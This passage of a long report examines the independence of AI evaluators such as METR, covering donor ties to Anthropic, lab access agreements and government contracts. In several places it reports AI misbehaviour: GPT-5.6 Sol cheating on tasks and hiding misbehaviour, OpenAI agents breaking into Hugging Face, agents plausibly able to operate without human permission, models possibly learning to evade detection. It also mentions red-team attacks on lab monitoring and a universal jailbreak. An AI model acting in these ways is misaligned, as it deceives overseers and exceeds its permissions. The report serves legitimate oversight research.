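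Money from Good Ventures is harder to trace to METR. Coefficient once funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team before becoming independent in 2023. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures appears on METR's current list of supporters, though the list is incomplete. Gyges found a more recent connection through the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. METR's latest funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it accounts for about a seventh. Gyges suspected a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admitted being unable to prove it.

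Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic and also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR lists the fund's recommendations among its sources of support, so only one organisation separates METR from an Anthropic investor.

| Link | Amount and date | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna move Anthropic shares to a nonprofit vehicle | Early 2025; $500 million by November 2025 | Forbes, as Protos reports; Moskovitz's statement | Documented, but the value is an estimate |
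| That vehicle is Good Ventures | $10.1 billion in total assets | Moskovitz refers to "our foundation"; the tax filing does not name Anthropic | Likely |
| The couple's fortune funds Coefficient | Most of $7 billion, since 2011 | Semafor | Documented |
| Coefficient funds a RAND programme, which funds METR | $10 million, in METR's latest funding | Gyges | Grants reported; any plan to route money to METR is inferred |
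| Coefficient funds the Tarbell Center | $3.7 million in two grants | Coefficient's grant archive, as Protos reports | Documented |
| Tallinn funds METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Amount and date not public on METR's funding page | METR names the fund as a source of recommendations | Documented |
| METR softens its findings to protect the shares | None | Bass infers it from the links above | Inferred |

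The last row depends on a long series of events. A harsh report from METR would have to lower Anthropic's value enough to reduce Good Ventures' spending, and that cut would have to reach METR through intermediaries, despite METR's other donors. METR's staff would also have to anticipate all this while writing the report. One report would therefore probably have very little effect on METR's income. Infobae reported that there was no evidence of METR acting on Anthropic's instructions.

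Bass's theory can also fit almost any finding. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating without human permission, but that they could not hide a large operation of this kind from an active investigation. Bass could count the first conclusion as alarmism that helps evaluators raise money, and the second as reassurance that protects Anthropic's shares.

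Donors could have a larger effect by choosing which groups exist. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. According to Transformer, PauseAI and similar groups are unlikely to get much of the money from Anthropic's shares. If donors with Anthropic shares pay for evaluators and leave the lab's opponents to find money elsewhere, the field will contain more evaluators and fewer opponents, even if nobody alters a report.

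Researchers could use grant databases to help test this by comparing what donors with and without lab shares give to groups that oppose labs. Even a clear difference could have an innocent explanation, since a donor might reject PauseAI because the donor thinks halting AI development is unwise or unachievable.

### Firewalls and shares held for charity

Moskovitz replied that he and Tuna get "no personal benefit" from the shares. This answers a suspicion of private profit, but the foundation's capacity to make grants still rises and falls with Anthropic's value. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, pointed out that the shares had not gone to Coefficient itself, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. That separation has limited significance because Good Ventures has no staff and the couple who fund it co-founded Coefficient. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president,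 Daniela Amodei.

The grantees also have their own rules about funding. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says it does not let donors control its reporting. METR says it has never been paid for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it tries to raise money from broad and independent sources. Such rules can prevent a donor from choosing a project or editing a report, but they do less to stop grantees from guessing what a donor would like and acting on it.

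Selling the shares would be a more complete remedy. If Good Ventures replaced them with a broad mix of investments, its budget would no longer depend much on one lab, and the financial part of Bass's argument would be much weaker. Public trading should make a sale easier, but the foundation would give up any further gains, which it could have spent on grants.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the lab they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Bass and Gyges complained about Anthropic shares held by METR's donors rather than by METR, and a ban on evaluators' own holdings does not cover those. METR's conflict-of-interest policy sets a broader test, based on whether a reasonable person with no tie to METR would have materially less trust in an assessment after reading the full details of any conflict.

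### Where the staff come from

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) centres on that test. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, called on labs to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Joe Bak-Coleman responded by mapping the ties between the forum's members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give where they calculate a dollar does the most good. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three.

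Bak-Coleman gives Page Hedley as one example. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University research centre with funding from effective altruist donors, and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. He also co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute before becoming chief executive of Guidelight, one of the forum's members. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman allows for exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

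Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" between BP and Shell and their assessors. He expects defenders to reply that donors have put their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former lab employees have sold theirs. He answers that the problem is the structure, whatever the motives of the people in it, and that evaluators must be independent and the public must see them that way. This argument is stronger than Bass's because it does not require anyone to have altered a finding.

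Bak-Coleman says that his map is not exhaustive and that he relied heavily on AI to build it, and he invites corrections. The map also lacks a comparison group. In a field as small as AI safety, many people will have shared an employer or a funder even if nobody has influenced anyone. A fairer test would compare evaluators' ties with those of financial auditors or aircraft inspectors, and would give more weight to a grant received this year than to a job left ten years ago.

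Sociologists would add that shared beliefs can matter as much as shared funding. People who meet at the same conferences may come to agree on which dangers to test for and which arguments to take seriously. Bak-Coleman cites a paper from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy for his claim that many of these groups grew with effective altruist funding. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, had registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

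People also move from funders to labs. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and left in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He showed a post explaining his reasons to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, and said he was speaking only for himself. Others have moved from grantmaking to evaluation. Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff, and Gyges says that several other prominent METR employees once held senior roles at Open Philanthropy.

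METR has disclosed some of these ties in a passage that Gyges quotes. It said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would force many people with such ties to step aside, because an auditor may not examine the books of a former partner or housemate. The comparison is fair as a standard to aim for, but an accounting firm can usually replace an auditor who steps aside with another qualified accountant.

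Evaluators have far fewer candidates to choose from. METR explained in its appeal for funds that labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they train their models, so it needs researchers the labs also want to hire. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers even with the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, not all of whom test models, while Anthropic has thousands of employees. Barring evaluators from hiring former lab employees would remove one source of bias, but it would also exclude many of the people best able to spot a weak safety argument.

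Headcounts also give a poor picture of how useful work divides among the sectors, because they weight every researcher equally. By McAleese's figures, just over a fifth of the people in the field worked in labs or government bodies. But a researcher inside a lab may have much more computing power and can study models that outsiders never see, while an outsider can publish criticism that an employee could not.

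Career records can show that an evaluator and a lab employee worked together, and funding records can show that both received money from the same donor. Someone would need earlier drafts of the evaluator's report and the messages between the evaluator and the lab to find out whether either connection changed a conclusion. If those are unavailable, a second team with different ties could repeat the test.

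### A pooled fund for assessors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) identifies several conflicts of interest that a list of donors would not reveal. For example, an assessor hired from a lab may still own shares in it that they cannot yet sell, and an assessor who hopes to work at a lab later may assess it too leniently. Declarations of shareholdings would expose the first conflict, and a waiting period before assessors could join a lab they had assessed would reduce the second.

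Their main proposal is that labs should pay for assessments without choosing who does them. Each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For a leading company in 2025, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. Assessors working with a single lab would have to rotate after a set period.

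The proposal builds on the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body. The fund combines company and philanthropic money, and the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially ran it independently. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the forum to provide the first share of money for the larger scheme, perhaps by expanding the existing fund.

When they wrote, they considered philanthropic support for assessors unpredictable and insufficient. With its $71 million, METR, the best-known evaluator, no longer seems to have that problem, though smaller evaluators may. A pooled fund would make evaluators less reliant on donors who own Anthropic shares, but more reliant on the labs as a group. METR could take part only if it relaxed its refusal of AI company money. The fund could choose and pay an assessor, but each lab would still decide what that assessor could see unless the law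 gave assessors a right of access.

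## Evaluation agreements: working with and inside the labs

Labs and evaluators settle the terms of access in private agreements, which cover what the evaluator may see, for how long, and what it may publish. METR's agreements are the best documented, because METR describes the main terms in its reports. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In 2023 it ran short tests on early versions of models, and by late 2026 it had staff working inside a lab.

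### From informal pilots to reviews of labs' arguments

METR was still a team within the Alignment Research Center when OpenAI let it test GPT-4 before the model's release in 2023. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and did not have the version that OpenAI eventually released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. In a 2024 statement, METR said that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and no lab had formally agreed to consider its findings when deciding on a release. METR called this work informal pilots and research collaborations. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, by contrast, describes the company's support since GPT-4 for "independent evaluations" of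 early models.

By October 2025 METR was also reviewing labs' own safety arguments. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of serious sabotage. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted drafts and answered further questions in writing and in conversation. A reviewer with both drafts can tell whether the public version leaves out anything important, but still relies on the lab for most of the evidence.

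In early 2026 METR ran a pilot that assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The labs could keep private information out of the report but had no right to approve the report itself, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. However, until a lab approved the use of its private information, it could have left the pilot without the public knowing.

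METR openly acknowledged that its need for good relations with labs had affected the work. It had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not think especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but its account is direct evidence of the pressure that resource dependence theory predicts, at least on decisions about what to include.

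### An unused right to block findings

OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these teams would check for confidential information and leave METR's judgements about risk alone, but OpenAI kept the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

OpenAI's right to block publication could have covered some of METR's most important findings. METR's main test estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, so it relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.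 It was also somewhat reassured about OpenAI's safety practices by internal incidents that the company had told it about. OpenAI could have blocked either conclusion to the extent that it rested on unpublished scores or incidents. Both conclusions were favourable to OpenAI, which would have had the same right to block damaging ones and more reason to do so.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator studies ten models and finds serious problems in two. The lab uses its right to block both unfavourable reports, and nobody outside knows those tests took place. Readers see eight favourable reports, all accurate, and may wrongly conclude that serious problems are rare.

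The right can affect a report even if the lab never uses it. An evaluator who expects a refusal may leave a finding out of the draft, and can then truthfully say that the lab changed nothing. METR said it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, which leaves open whether it had left anything out beforehand. METR thought the evaluation was an excellent step forward, but warned that the public should not rely on it as robust formal oversight.

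METR also gave a technical reason for wanting more access. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour were fairly obvious. If a later model appeared to behave better, it might have improved or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that evaluators could not tell which from an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

### Short stays and an incident investigation

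METR had already tried working inside labs on a small scale. In a three-week exercise that it reported in March 2026, one of its staff attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, looking for weak points in the monitoring. METR and Redwood Research then each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August for a similar exercise. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They used company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

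OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. On this point, the evaluators' terms were worse than METR's in the four-lab pilot, even though they saw more of OpenAI's systems.

That summer METR and Redwood investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An incident investigation has to establish what agents did and why from whatever records survive, whereas a pre-release test assesses what a model might do. In July METR had published a note on the questions such investigations should answer, the access they might need and how to share the results. The August report on the incident included an appendix on methods, but not the investigators' prompts or code.

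### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to embed evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly supported bringing in outside evaluators.

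Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge to the government is less specific than what Amodei and Altman promised, so a lab could keep it while giving evaluators much less access than an employee has.

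Negotiations were difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open. METR itself disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

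### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of arrangements for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic may require redactions in categories fixed in advance. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights, and their access is close to an employee's.

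Only METR is in the highest tier. Six of its staff have desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, by default, details of model architecture. Clubic reported that Anthropic feared leaks of architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

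SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic says newer partners get less until they have shown that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and its AI business, Faculty, to test models and their safeguards. It pays Accenture directly for the first phase, although it says evaluators should not depend financially on the lab they assess. Accenture has many other clients, so the fee may not make it dependent, but it still gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

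METR's older agreements with Anthropic continued after the new one began. On 20 October METR published a review of another chapter of the August report, on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they had taken on the work before the October announcement and had seen only the internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing. Another METR team was working that month under terms that gave Anthropic no such veto.

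### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord.

Apollo, a public benefit corporation that began as a nonprofit, has placed a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

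Apollo faces tighter limits on publishing what it learns from employees, which it can do only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. If an employee contacts the team and is not pre-approved by OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This could discourage an employee with a private worry from speaking at all.

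METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR chooses what to investigate in that run. Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies after a model's initial training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is analysing models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

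Critics judged the agreements against Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the arrangements did not meet Altman's promise.

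Press coverage does not settle every term of the 2026 arrangements, and a dash in the table marks each gap.

| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Access | Duration | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four-lab pilot | METR's donors; labs give free tokens | Internal models, unedited reasoning, private information | 16 February to 16 March | No lab approves the report, but each controls its private information and can leave silently |
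| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's donors; labs give free tokens | The model, its unedited reasoning and a completed questionnaire | – | OpenAI must approve and can block conclusions based on non-public information |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR's donors for METR; – for Redwood | Internal code, documents and some staff | 21 July to 11 August | Broad summary only; evaluators cannot disclose redactions |
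| METR at Anthropic, highest tier | METR's donors; labs give free tokens | Close to an employee's | From October | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, lowest tier | – | What Anthropic chooses to share for one chapter of a risk report | – | Anthropic must approve |
| Accenture and Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited than METR's | First phase under way | More limited than METR's |
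| Apollo at OpenAI | – | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Four months | Two reports; confidential evidence removable, unfavourable findings not |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Models' inner workings during training | – | Will publish some findings; main audience is OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | METR's donors; labs give free tokens | Models and records from one large training run | – | – |
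| Transluce at OpenAI | – | Alignment tests applied after initial training | – | – |

All ten arrangements are complementary because a lab supplies the access. The right to publish varies much more than the source of funding does. METR's donors covered its costs in both June and October, but OpenAI could block some of its conclusions in June. Anthropic had no veto over the findings of the METR team it embedded in October.

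### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter that now has more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No lab owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on their findings.
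- **Several viewpoints.** Each lab hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the lab's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation.** A lab cannot use lawsuits or the loss of funding to punish evaluators for unwelcome findings.
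- **Access.** Evaluators see what the lab's senior risk assessors see and can talk to staff one to one.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the letter's conditions, although the letter's access exceptions cover customer and other third-party data but not model architecture. Apollo's arrangement does not meet the access condition because it limits whom Apollo can talk to. Anthropic's payment to Accenture could be compatible with the letter, which permits fees that don't depend on the result.

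The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun using it. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, but according to AEF-1, evaluators often need 20. A dangerous result found in four days would still be valid, but finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, since testers may not have had time to fix failed tests or try other ways of drawing out the model's abilities.

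### Gaps in the rules and the power to withdraw

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) found several gaps in AEF-1's conflict rules. The checklist question is whether anyone on the evaluation currently also works for the tested company or a direct competitor, so it misses someone who has just left the company or is discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous four years. One person on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with the lab about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" on the checklist. Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own disclosures, which suggests that METR was more open here than the checklist required.

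He also noted that AEF-1 bars a company from controlling the evaluator that assesses it but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A longer look-back period and a rule on competitors would largely close these two gaps. It is harder to prevent an evaluator from being lenient with a lab now in the hope of access later, and Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address this problem.

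SE Gyges makes the related objection that METR's authority at Anthropic comes from Anthropic, which can revoke it. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away. Ending the arrangement now would embarrass Anthropic because it announced METR's role publicly. Gradually narrowing METR's access would attract less attention.

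Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and signed the forum's letter, thinks the problem is bargaining power. A lab can usually delay an evaluation or find a more accommodating evaluator, but an evaluator that wants to study a particular unreleased model has nobody else to ask. METR's admission that it designed the four-lab pilot partly around its relationships with companies supports this view.

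The evidence from the autumn negotiations is more mixed. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's embedded work after Amodei had publicly committed the company to outside assessment, so evaluators may gain bargaining power when a lab's reputation depends on keeping a promise. But Altman made a similar promise, and OpenAI's assessors got less access than he had described. METR may have got better terms at Anthropic because it had more bargaining power, or because it had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports and earned its trust.

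### What partial access revealed

Evaluators reply that even limited access can reveal things outsiders would otherwise miss. For example, the three-week exercise at OpenAI uncovered new weaknesses in its monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a stronger example. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the underlying rate had not changed, but that Anthropic's internal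 models made that argument untenable. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz was less surprised, since the labs had been reporting something similar. Confirmation from METR is still useful, because a lab may have commercial reasons to exaggerate its progress.

METR also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR published this on 5 November, before Anthropic's shares began trading later that month. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would have had good reason to leave out the judgement about the threshold.

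However, readers could not check much of the reasoning behind the acceleration estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept its main conclusions and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR, speaking for herself, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish enough evidence for outside scientists to reach their own conclusions, which would also expose evaluators who were too friendly to labs. She thought METR's Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard. The November assessment was further from it, even though METR had much deeper access.

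### Findings that stay inside the lab

Even when an evaluator publishes its terms in full, outsiders may be unable to tell what it withheld. The public can see that four labs completed METR's pilot, but not whether a fifth started and then left. Goodfire may find a serious flaw and tell only OpenAI's researchers, who might not fix it. If SecureBio writes a critical review and Anthropic refuses permission to publish it, readers may see no sign of the refusal.

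Rules on redactions help only when there is a report. Apollo's right to disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something goes a little further, because readers can at least learn that OpenAI declined. A public register could do more if labs and evaluators recorded each agreement in it when work began, with the evaluation's questions and a publication date. Outsiders could then see which evaluations had produced no report and ask why. Labs might object that registering a test would reveal the existence of an unreleased model, but an entry could leave out the model's name until release.

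## Contracts, advice and staff for governments

Governments disclose more than labs do about their dealings with AI safety organisations. A British procurement notice gives the supplier, the price and the number of bidders, but seldom records what the supplier delivered or whether officials acted on it. These records show nonprofits filling gaps in government while governments build their own teams to do similar work.

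### What governments have bought

The British institute runs many of its own tests but pays nonprofits for some research. On 1 July 2025 its parent department, DSIT, signed a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, part of an international nonprofit research group, for research and evaluations on cyberattacks and autonomous AI. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 18 organisations bid, and the contract's final value was twice the initial estimate.

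Three months later the department hired SaferAI, a French nonprofit, for £63,542.92 to review the institute's methods of assessing risk. SaferAI was the only bidder. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) cites an absence of competition "for technical reasons", which suggests that few outsiders were qualified to check the government's testers. The department also paid Mila, a nonprofit research institute in Montreal, £720,000 to help with the International AI Safety Report, a review of research by experts from many countries. It wanted a specialist organisation to find and recruit those experts, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025).

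The government-owned National Physical Laboratory got £10.5 million before tax to run a Centre for AI Measurement, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The centre will study how to evaluate AI systems, especially highly capable ones. Its contract is worth nearly twice as much as the three nonprofit contracts combined. Those three total less than 9% of the institute's budget for one year.

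The institute also gives grants. In 2024 it launched an £8.5 million programme with the Alan Turing Institute and UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder. Computer Weekly reported that the most promising proposals could receive further funding.

The European Union has bought a wider range of help. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and in 2025 it sought contractors to help assess the risks. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender's total value at €9,080,000, split into six lots. Five cover particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covers software for testing AI agents. According to the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors on the five risk lots hold workshops, propose risk thresholds, brief officials and build tests that only the Commission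 may use.

FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, leads the three-year project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, along with three subcontractors, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). METR advises the AI Office on loss of control. The contractors also include a consultancy, Technopolis, which is working on the lot for sociotechnical risks, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

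American records are less detailed. SecureBio (2026) called its European work its second major government contract for biological tests, after an award from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but did not give the value of either.

| Public body | Recipient | Work | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK science department | Mila | International AI Safety Report | £720,000 | May 2025 |
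| UK institute | Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations | £5 million | July 2025 |
| UK institute | SaferAI | Review of the institute's methods | £63,542.92 | October 2025 |
| UK science department | National Physical Laboratory | Centre for AI Measurement | £10.5 million | 2026 |
| EU AI Office | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI and subcontractors | CBRN risks | Part of €9.08 million | February 2026 |
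| EU AI Office | METR | Loss of control | Not public; a "small part" of METR's income | Not public |
| US centre | SecureBio | Biological tests | Not public | Before February 2026 |

The European sums are small. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth about €500,000 a year for three years, and FAR.AI would have to share that among six organisations. The whole tender is worth about a seventh of what METR raised in six months of 2026.

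The contractors also have less freedom than Salamon's concept of third-party government implies. They may shape a threshold or find a dangerous capability, but the Commission controls the tests they build, and only the Commission can order a company to restrict a model.

### People who moved into government

Nonprofits train people who go on to work for governments, a subsidy that does not appear in procurement notices. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, had co-founded GovAI and worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. In 2025 a record 74 people took part in GovAI's three-month fellowship, and former members of its programmes went on to the institute, the US Senate and Google DeepMind. GovAI's donors therefore pay to train some of the institute's staff.

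Many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join, and all but its senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Star also reported that Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute, had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold holdings to avoid a conflict of interest.

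American recruitment has been more erratic. In 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct its centre, then reversed the decision during onboarding, according to a press report cited in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

### Evaluators before and after the British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, does not seem to have simply replaced nonprofit evaluators. Earlier that year, the team that became METR had run short, informal tests of GPT-4 and Claude. The institute soon worked on a larger scale. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that the institute published results for four models in its first year and tested several others before release. Its work covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous AI, effects on society and the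 strength of safeguards. The institute tried to choose areas where government had special expertise and to avoid duplicating other people's work.

Outside evaluators grew anyway, and their work changed. METR once concentrated on measuring what AI agents could do. It now also investigates incidents and studies whether agents might act in ways no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain them. SecureBio kept evaluating models even though the institute ran its own biological tests, and it assessed GPT-5.5's knowledge of virology when OpenAI released the model in April 2026.

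This is evidence against wholesale replacement, but we can't tell from it what METR would have done without the institute. Over the same three years, models improved, donors grew richer and labs gave evaluators more access. Any of these changes could have hidden a fall in donations for tests the institute had taken over. A better comparison would track only donations for cyberattack testing. METR's donor list omits amounts, so it can't be used to make that comparison or to confirm Salamon's prediction of a rising state share.

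The state has also made nonprofits' work cheaper. The institute built a testing framework called Inspect that anyone can use for free, so a small evaluator can spend its money on designing tests instead of writing the software to run them.

The institute can take over only part of the nonprofits' work. It has no regulatory power, its researchers do not learn how labs train their leading models, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star. Nonprofits that publish their findings still give the public information that the state does not.

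The testing of GPT-5.5 showed that a large budget helps little without legal authority. The institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute, much like a nonprofit, could not properly test the final version. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

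### When political interest fell and returned

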